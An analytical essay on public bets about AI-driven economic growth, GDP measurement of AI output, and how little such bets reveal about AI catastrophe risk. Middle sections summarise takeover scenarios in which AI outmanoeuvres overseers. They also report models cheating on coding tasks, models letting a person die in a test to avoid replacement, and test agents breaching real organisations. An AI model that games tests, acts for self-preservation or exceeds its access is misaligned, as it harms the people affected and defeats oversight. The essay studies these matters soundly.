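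The wording of the Caplan–Karnofsky bet doesn't include the date they agreed to it. They seem to have made it around the end of 2024 or in 2025, judging by its 2024 baseline and Karnofsky's expectation of something unprecedented "in the next 20 years". Moll's document is better in this respect because it links each main clause to a dated post.

The most unusual phrase in the wording is "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan promises to try to count "weird" production that official statistics might leave out, such as things that autonomous AI systems build in outer space. Karnofsky had in mind AI systems that produce huge amounts for their own purposes, without enriching or attacking humans. Statisticians might leave this output out of GWP because the systems did not belong to any country.

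Karnofsky let his opponent, Caplan, decide what such output amounts to. Caplan points out that this makes him the judge in his own case, and says he is humbled by the trust. Several things limit the risk that he will wrongly deny a loss. Karnofsky believes that his side would have lost in every previous 20-year period of human history, so if he wins, the evidence will probably be hard to deny. The wording also requires only that Caplan find it "plausible" that output has quadrupled, not that he be certain. And if he denied a loss to save $5,000, he would put his public betting record at risk.

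Sincere disagreement about the result is probably a greater danger than dishonesty. Caplan expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, and a person with that view might decide that a vast factory in space, making things nobody wants, adds little to world output. A close result would also be awkward, and one of his readers has imagined growth stopping at 3.99 times the 2024 level.

Under Caplan's terms, if either man dies or becomes incapacitated, neither owes any money, but the bet will still have an official winner. Caplan named Alex Tabarrok, Maxwell Tabarrok and Zixuan Ma, in that order, to decide who won. If neither happens, the loser must pay and publicly concede within three months of a clear result.

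Even when a bet has a precise threshold, the two sides may have different events in mind. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan describes a wager with Matthew Barnett, who believes that AI could greatly accelerate growth. Barnett wins if, by the start of 2043, gross world product (GWP) in any year "exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak value", which means a rise of more than 30%. Yet when Caplan explains why he expects to win, he asks how GWP could "more than double in a year", as if the bet required growth of 130%. He may only have been exaggerating, but if he misread the threshold, he gave Barnett much better terms than he intended.

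### What official GDP may miss

The worse official statistics are at measuring an economy full of AI, the more the word "conceptually" helps Karnofsky. Economists have studied three possible gaps in these statistics: free services, collapsing prices, and output that no human buys.

GDP mostly counts things people pay for. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, cite about 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so only about 4% of users were paying. The national accounts do not explicitly show the free service the others received as household consumption. One proposed remedy, GDP-B, uses surveys to ask how much money people would accept to give up a free product. The August bettors use ordinary GDP, so a free service worth thousands of dollars a year to every American might barely help MacAskill's side. But a fuller measure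 would not necessarily favour him, because the national accounts also leave out costs of AI. Brookings' *Counting AI* lists cyber risk and lost privacy among them.

Collapsing prices also make real output hard to measure. Statisticians calculate it by dividing spending by a price index. If spending on AI doubles while the price of AI of a given quality halves, real AI output has quadrupled. If the index misses the fall in price, output appears only to have doubled.

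*Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), by Anton Korinek, whose affiliations include the Anthropic Institute, and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada, estimates how large this effect could be. They found that the lowest price of a token (roughly a fragment of a word) at a given level of test performance fell by about 97% a year. Because AI models were also giving longer answers, they reduced this to 94%, which means that a dollar bought about 16 times as much as a year earlier. They estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by 142% in 2025, to $219 billion, while the sector's quality-adjusted output grew by about 2,270%. They write that standard statistical agencies would treat even a quality-adjusted price fall of 20–30% a year as an outlier.

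Other methods give much slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) cites an OECD index of AI prices that fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or roughly 58% a year. At that rate, a dollar buys about 2.4 times as much after a year, not 16 times. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the OECD index averages across different kinds of AI. But both depend on a measure of quality, which researchers usually have to infer from test scores, and these no longer distinguish good models from better ones once most score near the top.

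Even the faster decline would not have produced explosive GDP growth so far. Firms use most AI output to make other things, and GDP counts only the final product. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that if all the quality improvement had passed directly into final output, it would have added at most 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. Official growth in 2025 was 2.1%, so the corrected rate would be at most about 6%. They do not claim that today's errors materially change the headline figures.

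They are concerned about what happens if AI starts to replace human labour. Better computer chips and free websites could add only so much to the economy, because people still needed time and attention to use them. If AI can do the work by itself, that limit weakens and the errors could become much larger.

Whether GDP counts output that no human buys depends partly on who owns it. GDP includes investment, so if an American company's robots built more robots for the company, official statistics should in principle count them. They might not count production by AI systems that no person, company or country owned, which is the case Karnofsky was worried about. Korinek and McKelvey propose a separate "AI GDP", which treats the AI sector as an island that imports electricity and human labour and sells its services to everyone else. They estimate that it was about $250 billion in 2025. This measure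 could show the AI sector growing rapidly while the human economy changed little, but the August bet would still be resolved by the official figure. That bet also covers only the United States, so explosive growth in another country would not help MacAskill.

The economist Philip Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), raises a problem that better data cannot solve. Real consumption growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, with each good weighted by its share of spending:

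growth = (share₁ × growth₁) + (share₂ × growth₂) + …

Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose number grows by 1% a year. People still have as much food as before, and they also have music. But as food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their money on quartets, and measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%. He finds something similar in books. Anyone can open unlimited free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

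AI could therefore produce vastly more of the existing goods, and many new ones, while real GDP grew at an unremarkable rate, even if statisticians made no mistakes. Trammell thinks full automation is likely, but he sees about a 50% chance that growth will never exceed ten times its present rate. Ten times the US growth rate of 2025 would be 21%, not far above the August threshold. So Moll may win the bet in some futures that nobody would call normal.

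This is also a problem for Caplan, because in Trammell's examples real output depends on the order in which goods appear and disappear. Two economies that end up with the same goods can have different real output, so "four times the real GWP of 2024" might have no single correct value for Caplan to estimate. He would have to decide what the phrase ought to mean, and Karnofsky has agreed to accept his answer.

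### An official number or a judge

A physical measure can avoid some of these difficulties. An earlier version of Barnett's bet, made with Ted Sanders, also let him win if world energy consumption exceeded 130% of its previous peak, while the version with Caplan uses GWP alone. Energy doesn't have to be adjusted for quality, and AI systems that sell nothing to humans still need it. Trammell also recommends energy for measuring how quickly civilisation is using up the resources available to it. But an economy can grow by using energy more efficiently, and data centres can use a lot of it on computations that turn out to be worth little.

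The official series seems the better choice for the August bet. Five people have $300,000 at stake between them, and a published figure leaves them much less to argue about than an opponent's opinion would. Their threshold is also so far above normal growth that measurement errors of a few points would matter only if the economy had already accelerated sharply. The drawback is that Moll's side could win even if the world had changed enormously in ways GDP does not capture.

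Karnofsky had more reason to want a judge, because he wanted the bet to cover futures so strange that official statistics might no longer describe them. One of his two ways to win is a collapse that halves world output, which might also stop governments from publishing reliable figures. Caplan could still judge the bet from whatever evidence remained.

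## If the economy stays normal, does that show AI is safe?

If US growth stays near 2% until the end of 2033, Moll will win the August bet, but that would show the warnings about AI were wrong only if AI had to transform the economy before it could cause a catastrophe. Researchers who worry about AI disagree about which would come first, and some of the most pessimistic expect growth to look ordinary until it is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

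Growth and catastrophe are separate questions, so there are four combinations. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

| | No AI catastrophe | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy stays normal** | AI spreads slowly, as electricity did, and people keep control of it | AI systems escape human control while most firms are still working out how to use them |
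| **Economy is transformed** | AI does most of the work, output soars, and people remain in charge | Output soars, and people lose control before, during or after the boom |

A bet on growth can settle whether the economy stayed normal, but it doesn't settle whether AI is safe. A normal economy is reassuring only to someone who thinks catastrophe is less likely when growth is normal than when it is extreme.

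Caplan pictures AI as another electricity, which would mean a normal economy and no catastrophe. Barnett, who bet Caplan that GWP would jump 30%, thinks a boom without a catastrophe is quite possible, and such a boom could win him the bet. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reject the claim that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, using the same 30% threshold to define explosive growth. It warns against high confidence because the forecast relies on economic models in conditions where nobody has seen them work.

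The two kinds of catastrophe differ mainly in timing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, said in 2021 that he mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. In other scenarios, people lose control before an economic boom starts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked with Alexander on *AI 2027*, imagines a government that takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI costing $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to replace many workers, but clever enough to outmanoeuvre the people who might have restrained it. Growth then picks up over several years as costs fall. MacAskill's side could win its bet in that future, but too late for the win to serve as a warning.

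### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Kokotajlo's scenario comes from *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the fullest argument that economic growth is a poor guide to AI risk. He was answering researchers who used growth to predict when powerful AI would arrive. Some had told him that if he saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032, he must also see nearly a 50% chance that the world economy would be growing by 8% a year by 2025. Growth in 2025 was far below 8%, so anyone who accepted that inference should have become much more doubtful about transformative AI by 2032. Kokotajlo had rejected the inference in advance, so he had no such reason to change his mind.

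He starts from the purpose of the forecast. People who want to prevent a catastrophe need to know when they will lose most of their ability to do so. He calls this the point of no return. It could come long before any visible disaster, for instance when a company deploys a flawed system that nobody can later correct. He expects it to be more a gradual loss of influence than a single day.

Kokotajlo thinks that only AI is likely to speed up growth within the next twenty years, though space mining or fusion power might do it in principle. Faster growth and the point of no return would therefore both be effects of progress in AI. Each would require certain capabilities and would follow them after some delay. They would arrive together only if the capabilities and the delays matched, and he thinks anyone who expects this has to explain why. He compares using growth to predict AI with using temperature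 trends to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

So far the argument shows only that the order is uncertain. To show that the point of no return could well come first, he gives several reasons why seizing power might be easier than speeding up the world economy:

- **Cost.** To replace workers across the economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to control a political faction.
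- **Time.** Faster growth requires new products, new factories and victories over established firms. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
- **Opposition.** A dangerous AI might not need to defeat an army. It might only have to persuade governments and companies to keep ignoring the fairly small group of people who want more safeguards.
- **Secrecy and regulation.** Rival governments might keep their best AI for themselves, or rules might keep AI out of most industries until it was powerful enough to get round them.

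Kokotajlo does not claim this is conclusive, and he accepts that growth might speed up years before the point of no return. When a reader asked what he counted as an acceleration, he suggested growth of 9% or more a year. The August bet requires 15%, so if he is right about which comes first, the bet would give even less warning than the measure he was criticising.

The argument about delays seems hard to dispute. The claim that control would probably be lost first is less well supported, because it depends on stories about political and military takeover that nobody has been able to test. Kokotajlo later endorsed that claim in a review of his own post, and added that most AI risk comes from scenarios of this kind.

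The historical evidence in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* has not held up as well. The paper notes that European empires already ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world output did not really accelerate until about 1850. In a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replied that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14% a year. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, whereas the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. An observer who knew what growth was normal could have seen that something had changed.

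Kokotajlo conceded that the case supported him less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most technologically advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth would probably speed up there first. By that reasoning, the August bet, which follows US output, is a better early warning than Caplan's bets on world output.

In a LessWrong comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, another reader quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on technologies such as the steam engine and the computer. These raised output in the long run, but firms first had to reorganise around them, which could reduce output and employment for a while. A few years of disappointing growth are therefore compatible with the early stages of a technological revolution, as well as with a technology that never has much economic effect.

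Bets could instead depend on something closer to the danger. Kokotajlo suggests asking whether smaller failures come before the large ones, how varied the leading AI systems are, how many projects are near the front, how worried people are, and how strange the world has become, though he admits that this doesn't give precise resolution criteria. Tom Davidson proposes a more numerical measure in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*: the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that training the more capable system would take 10,000 times as much effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms). An AI that could do a lawyer's job would count even if the law forbade it to practise. But no statistical agency publishes such a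 figure, so bettors would again have to argue about what AI "could" do.

### Would growth speed up first?

Paul Christiano, another researcher who takes the danger seriously, expects warning signs in the economy. Under a test he proposed, the "takeoff" of AI is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without that earlier period. AI Impacts, a research group, has compared this test with estimates of past world output. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve far faster growth than any in the history of the world economy.

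Christiano argues that people will build very good AI before overwhelmingly powerful AI, and that very good AI will be worth a great deal of money. If a system can do something astonishing in a day, an earlier one could probably have done it in a month, and somebody would have paid for that. He expects companies to invest so heavily that they leave few large improvements for anyone to stumble upon.

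A reply to the essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* defends this view with a simple model. The essay doubts that AI would show up in GDP well before it became superintelligent. The reply supposes that AI can do any work a human can, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the figures are:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
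|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The economy first doubles within a year between years 4 and 5. It almost doubles over the four years before that, from 101.2 to 200, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Growth passes 15% in year 3, so a bet like MacAskill's would pay out two years before the end of the table.

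The result depends on how fast AI output grows. If it rose tenfold every year, the economy could grow by 1%, then 11%, then 100%. Progress would be just as smooth, but no four-year doubling would come before the one-year doubling, and growth would not pass 15% until the year the economy doubled. The model also assumes that people deploy AI as soon as it can do the work. Christiano himself put the chance of a one-year doubling without an earlier four-year doubling at about 30%.

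Yudkowsky rejects the assumption about work. In a September 2021 debate with Christiano, he pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the delay came from getting permission to sell it, so AI that designed vaccines in an hour would hardly shorten the wait. He expected similar delays for houses, medical devices and self-driving cars, which regulators might not approve until after the world had ended. He thought only an AI powerful enough to get round governments could transform the economy, and that such an AI would also be powerful enough to kill everyone.

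He also doubted that the dangerous system would resemble systems already earning money. Researchers built the first nuclear reactor as an odd prototype, outside the main areas of military spending. A reactor slightly below the critical point does very little, but a small increase past that point makes the reaction grow by itself. If AI has a similar threshold, earlier systems could have almost none of the dangerous system's effect despite containing nearly all the same technology.

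According to Kokotajlo, Christiano later told him he still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano thought companies would develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so the products would have months or years to speed up the economy before much better versions appeared. This answers part of the objection, because software can spread without new factories, but it doesn't answer the part about regulators.

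### Why they could not find an economic bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed very sharply about the end of the world, and Christiano was eager to bet, but they found it very hard to turn their disagreement into a bet on the economy.

Part of the trouble was that their forecasts for the next few years were nearly the same. Christiano expected smooth progress that would eventually become overwhelming, while Yudkowsky expected mostly ordinary progress followed by a sudden catastrophe. Until the catastrophe, both men would forecast by extending the same trends. They considered the revenue from Codex, an OpenAI system that writes computer code, which Christiano expected to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two, so he had no rival forecast to bet on.

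Growth itself looked like a more promising subject for a bet. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would fit Christiano's view much better than his own, though his own did not rule it out. But Christiano could win as soon as the growth figures came out, whereas Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended. After a year of normal growth and no catastrophe, neither would have won, and both could say that powerful AI had not arrived yet.

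A deadline did not solve this. Christiano later offered to bet that there was more than a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, provided both men felt automation was responsible. Yudkowsky would win early if the end looked too close for four such years to happen first, for example if the economy grew by less than 10% one year and 50% the next. Christiano admitted that these conditions were somewhat arbitrary and that it was unsatisfying to pay someone just before the end.

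They also misjudged each other. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view made it more likely that fairly ordinary programmers would earn $10 million a year and that someone would spend $10 trillion training a single AI model. Christiano did not expect many such programmers, and he thought people would face the main danger from AI before anyone spent that much. They eventually found a concrete disagreement about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which has no direct connection with GDP.

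The August bet has a similar problem. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's view could sensibly take Moll's side, because they would expect growth to stay below 15% for as long as anyone was alive to measure it. People betting on a normal economy could therefore include both those who think AI is harmless and those who think it will kill them.

### What a flat economy does count against

Economic evidence is still relevant to AI risk, because many people's fears involve mass automation. They imagine AI running companies, armies and power grids before it turns against anyone, or people losing political influence because nobody needs their labour. If AI has hardly affected employment or output by 2033, the conditions for those dangers will probably not have arrived. Anyone who expected those conditions by 2030 should then admit they were wrong.

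For someone who agrees with Christiano, a flat economy also suggests that the most dangerous systems are still some years away, which leaves more time to prepare. It is much weaker evidence about how those systems will behave, because nobody has built them yet.

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky can keep their view if the economy stays flat, but then they cannot count slow growth as evidence for it either. Christiano made this complaint in 2021. He was willing to accept that their disagreement might have no observable consequences, but in that case he did not think Yudkowsky should claim that events had proved him right.

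Barnett and colleagues make this point much more forcefully in their response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training gives AI systems strange goals that nobody intended. Barnett and colleagues ask for testable predictions about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, not for the superintelligence itself as proof, and say that a theory without such predictions is "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare the idea that helpful AI systems are hiding murderous intentions to the suspicion that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office is plotting to poison everyone, and say that nobody should believe either without specific evidence.

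They also deny that a sharp line will separate harmless AI from AI that nobody can stop. Microsoft is already hard to shut down, but it cannot take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice and correct faults, as engineers did with cars and planes.

This is a strong objection to anyone who treats the theory as established. But a theory that no growth bet can test may still be testable in other ways, and it may also be true. Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from existing systems, including a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and several that chose to let a person die in an invented scenario to avoid being replaced. Barnett and colleagues reply that cheating and self-preservation are familiar human faults, so they are not evidence of alien goals. Both sides are arguing about how AI behaves, which bears more directly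 on the risk than GDP does. The comparison with biscuits is also somewhat weak, because people know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners, but they have no experience of AI systems that can outwit everyone.

The complaint applies to optimists as well. Someone who expected explosive growth to end in disaster could have made the same bet as Barnett. If Barnett wins, that will be good evidence against Caplan's view of AI but almost none against Yudkowsky's.

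### Break-ins during an ordinary year

One reader of Kokotajlo's post gave about an 80% chance that language models would not push annual GDP growth above 20% within ten years, but also an 80% chance that AI persuasion would become a serious problem in that time. The reader also worried that AI agents would seek power, mainly by hacking, and gave that about a 20% chance.

AI agents hacked real organisations in 2026, though investigators could not identify any bid for power. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations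 during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

US unemployment was near 4% that year, less than a quarter of deBoer's limit. An economist could not have detected the break-in from labour market data alone, because a break-in during a test does not put many people out of work. AI systems can therefore become more dangerous in at least one respect while the main economic indicators hardly move.

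These intrusions don't show that catastrophe is likely. They took place during tests, people discovered them, and the companies responded. METR thought the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Barnett and colleagues could reasonably place these events in their middle stage, where developers find faults and fix them. Kokotajlo would probably call them warning shots, his term for smaller failures that people can learn from before a catastrophe. Both descriptions can be true, and how reassuring they are depends on whether the fixes still work on much more capable systems.

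## How much should the result change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how far the result of a bet should move someone who has been watching it. In its odds form, the rule is

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

The odds compare how probable the observer thinks two rival views are. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result was under one view than under the other. An observer who finds both views equally believable starts at odds of 1:1, or a 50% probability for each.

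Suppose one side of a growth bet gives the event a 30% chance, the other gives it 2%, and an observer starts out thinking each side is equally likely to be right. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.02, or 15 to 1 in favor of the first side, and the observer's confidence in that side rises from 50% to about 94%. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.98/0.70, or 1.4 to 1 in favor of the second side, and the observer's confidence in the first side falls only to about 42%.

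| Forecasts of the two sides | Ratio if the event happens | Confidence in the first side | Ratio if it does not happen | Confidence in the first side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 2% | 15 to 1 for the first side | 94% | 1.4 to 1 for the second | 42% |
| 5% and 0.1% | 50 to 1 for the first side | 98% | 1.05 to 1 for the second | 49% |
| 80% and 2% | 40 to 1 for the first side | 98% | 4.9 to 1 for the second | 17% |

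With forecasts of 5% and 0.1%, the event would almost decide the matter, but its absence moves the observer by about one percentage point.

This imbalance follows from a general law that Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, states as a matter of probability theory. The average of what you expect to believe after seeing the evidence has to equal what you believe now, since otherwise you should already have changed your mind. For a bet, this means that

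chance of the event × rise if it happens = chance of no event × fall if it does not.

An observer who thinks a 30% forecast and a 2% forecast are equally likely to be right gives the event a 16% chance. If the event happens, the observer's confidence in the 30% forecast rises by about 44 percentage points, and if it doesn't, that confidence falls by about 8. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out, so the usual outcome of a bet on an extreme event is the one that changes the observer's mind least.

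Yudkowsky's example of breaking this law comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 described the logic of witch trials. An accused woman's fear was treated as proof of her guilt, and so was her calm. To avoid the same mistake, anyone who would treat 15% growth as vindicating MacAskill has to let ordinary growth count against him. But Moll's supporters can claim ordinary growth only as weak evidence against him.

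A sceptic's win is much stronger evidence against someone who was confident. If one side gave an extreme outcome an 80% chance and the other gave it 2%, a quiet outcome would cut an observer's confidence in the first side from 50% to 17%. Alexander's numbers imply roughly a 4% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by February 2029, so an ordinary US economy at that point would favour someone who thought this impossible by only 1.04 to 1. Suleyman expected AI to automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months. He gave no probability, but if he meant 80%, a miss would favour a sceptic who had said 2% by almost 5 to 1.

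The odds of a bet show only which side of the break-even point each party is on, so they don't supply these ratios. If the two sides of the August bet really put the chances at 21% and 19%, even 15% growth would move an observer who thought both sides equally likely to be right only from 50% to 52.5%. To learn much from the result, the observer needs to know both sides' actual forecasts, preferably ones made beforehand.

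The observer should also consider how high growth was, not just who won. If output per person grew by 14% in 2032 and then slowed, Moll would collect the money. But people who regard AI as an ordinary technology would have thought 14% growth almost as unlikely as 15%, so it would be strong evidence against their view.

### What an Olympiad medal was worth

Christiano and Yudkowsky did this arithmetic in advance when they disagreed about how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives Christiano's forecast as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%. A gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, which Christiano called one "bit" of credit (each bit doubles the ratio). No gold medal would favour Christiano by 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit.

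In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad under the same rules as human contestants (Willison 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). A Manifold market on the question later resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

Christiano had also written that a medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI capabilities, from 30% to 50%. He gave the medal only an 8% chance, so by the law of expected evidence, a failure should have lowered the first probability to about 24% and the second to about 28%.

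Christiano first suggested that an observer who had trusted both men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a medal. A reader thought 1.05 times as much would be more reasonable, which would raise Yudkowsky's share of the observer's trust from 50% to 51% instead of 67%. Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas observers wanted to know whose broader model of AI was right. A good model can produce a bad forecast if someone applies it carelessly, so the ratio between two forecasts usually overstates the evidence about the models behind them.

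The subject of the bet weakened the evidence further. Christiano's views about smooth progress concerned crowded, valuable fields where companies had already invested heavily, but few people had invested in proving theorems. When the market resolved, one reader admitted losing track of which models had produced the disagreement.

Observers may not revise their beliefs even when the arithmetic is clear. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the bettor's opponent, Michael Vassar, asks how to turn winning such bets "into people actually updating". Writing down the intended revision beforehand, as Christiano did, at least makes it harder to dismiss the result afterwards as unimportant.

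### From growth to danger

The evidence is even weaker when the bet is about growth and the dispute is about catastrophe, because people with very different estimates of the danger can make similar growth forecasts. In an example with invented numbers, an observer gives equal weight to four views, each with its own forecast for the August bet.

| View | Chance of 15% growth by the end of 2033 | Observer's confidence before | After 15% growth | After ordinary growth |
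|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, probably without a boom first | 10% | 25% | 11% | 29% |
| A boom, then catastrophe | 40% | 25% | 43% | 19% |
| Ordinary technology, no catastrophe | 2% | 25% | 2% | 32% |
| A boom, no catastrophe | 40% | 25% | 43% | 19% |

Explosive growth would nearly rule out the view that AI is an ordinary technology, with a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 between the boom view and that one. But it would raise the observer's total confidence in the two catastrophic views only from 50% to 54%, and ordinary growth would lower it to 49%. The average probability of explosive growth is 25% under the catastrophic views and 21% under the unworried ones, so the likelihood ratio for danger is only 1.2 to 1.

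A win for MacAskill's side can even lower the observer's confidence in catastrophe, since Yudkowsky thought rapid growth before the end of the world fitted Christiano's view better than his own. If the observer considered only a sudden catastrophe and a harmless boom, thought them equally likely, and gave explosive growth a 10% chance under the first and a 40% chance under the second, then explosive growth would favour the harmless boom by 4 to 1. The observer's confidence in catastrophe would fall from 50% to 20%.

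These calculations assume that the result doesn't change how dangerous AI is under each view. In practice, someone who saw the economy grow by 15% might also conclude that powerful AI had arrived sooner than expected, leaving less time to make it safe. That would be a reason to worry more, but it relies on an argument about preparation time, not on the bet alone.

### Several bets and several deadlines

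Christiano wished that he and Yudkowsky had "a bigger portfolio of bets", since a single bet changes opinion so little. Several independent results would change it more. If the sceptic gave each of five unrelated events a 2% chance, the other side gave each 30%, and none of them happened, the combined likelihood ratio would be 1.4 to the fifth power, or about 5.4 to 1 in the sceptic's favour. An observer who began evenly divided would then give the other side about a 16% chance of being right, compared with 42% after one such result.

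The multiplication works only if, on each view, learning one result would not help to predict the others. Five bets on explosive growth in the same decade would not meet this condition, and if their results always matched, all five would provide no more evidence than one. In the extreme case of the August wager, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out three separate bets between pairs of people, all on the same event, so three people winning would be no more evidence than one person winning.

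Ignoring the connection between the bets causes the largest error when the event happens. Three independent successes, each with a ratio of 15 to 1, would give a combined ratio of 3,375 to 1, but three bets that all paid out because of one boom would still give only 15 to 1.

Successive deadlines help a view that spreads its probability over time, because no single period of ordinary growth counts heavily against it. Suppose one side gives explosive growth a 30% chance by 2033, 50% by 2040 and 70% by 2050, while the other gives it 2%, 4% and 6%. If growth stays ordinary throughout, an observer who started out 50% confident in the first side moves to 42% in 2033, 34% in 2040 and 24% in 2050. By 2050, the evidence favors the second side by 0.94/0.30, or about 3.1 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for the three dates would count the earlier years more than once, because each ratio covers the whole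 period up to its date.

A forecaster can legitimately spread the probability if they do it beforehand, but they then gain less credit if the growth arrives in time. If it arrived by 2033, someone who had put 90% on that outcome would gain three times as much credit as someone who had put 30% on it.

The same reasoning shows how little can be learned from one year of the August bet. It had about 7.4 years to run when the parties agreed to it. If a person gives the event a 20% chance over that period, and the same chance *h* in each year that it has not yet happened, then

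(1 − *h*)^7.4 = 0.80,

so *h* is about 3%. That person expects any given year to be quiet with 97% probability. Even compared with a rival who thinks such growth impossible, one quiet year gives a ratio of 1/0.97, or 1.03 to 1, and moves an evenly divided observer from 50% to about 49%.

The person's forecast for the rest of the bet should fall slightly more, from 20% to about 17.5%, but mainly because there is one less year in which the event could happen. The chance is also unlikely to be the same every year. AI has to spread through the economy before it can raise growth this much, so the fast-growth side probably expects most of the chance to fall in the later years. If so, an ordinary 2027 should change their minds even less, and an ordinary 2033 should change them rather more.

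### Credit for the person who predicted disaster

After a rare event, people look for whoever predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* why this can reward bad forecasters. In one simulation, they compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who used the same information but always added a large fixed amount to the forecast. Across all 10,000 cases, the extremist's average squared error was about ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67). But in only the highest 5% or so of outcomes, the extremist's error was smaller (1.61 against 2.12).

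The same thing can happen with yearly forecasts of a crisis. Suppose that one person gives a crisis a 30% chance every year and another gives it 2%. Nine quiet years pass, and a crisis comes in the tenth. Someone who looks only at the tenth year will favour the first person by 15 to 1. Over all ten years, the ratio is

15 × (0.70/0.98)⁹ ≈ 0.7,

so the second person has the slightly better record. Neither did very well, since a crisis came once in ten years. The fair comparison includes every forecast, or at least picks out forecasts by what the forecaster said and not by what happened later.

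Forecasters who understand this have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that if people check forecasts only after an extreme event, forecasters lose nothing by raising a false alarm and benefit greatly if an alarm happens to be right. Betting partly corrects this, because MacAskill's side has to pay $60,000 if nothing unusual happens. Publicity could still restore the incentive to exaggerate if newspapers reported a win for the fast-growth side in 2031 but ignored its loss in 2034.

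### Should losing prompt soul-searching?

In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) argued that a financial failure of AI should lead to deep rethinking in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and directs a lot of money to AI risk. After the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors, many members seriously asked what they had got wrong. Bouchard wanted them to do the same after a crash in AI investment.

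Bouchard feared that people might avoid the question by reinterpreting a failed prediction until it seemed correct, or by repeatedly moving the date, as Bouchard says Elon Musk did when he predicted in about seven successive years that Teslas would soon drive themselves. Moving the date after each failure is very different from spreading probability over several years in advance. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance each year for seven years and it never happens, the likelihood ratio favors a rival who said 10% each year by about 37,000 to 1.

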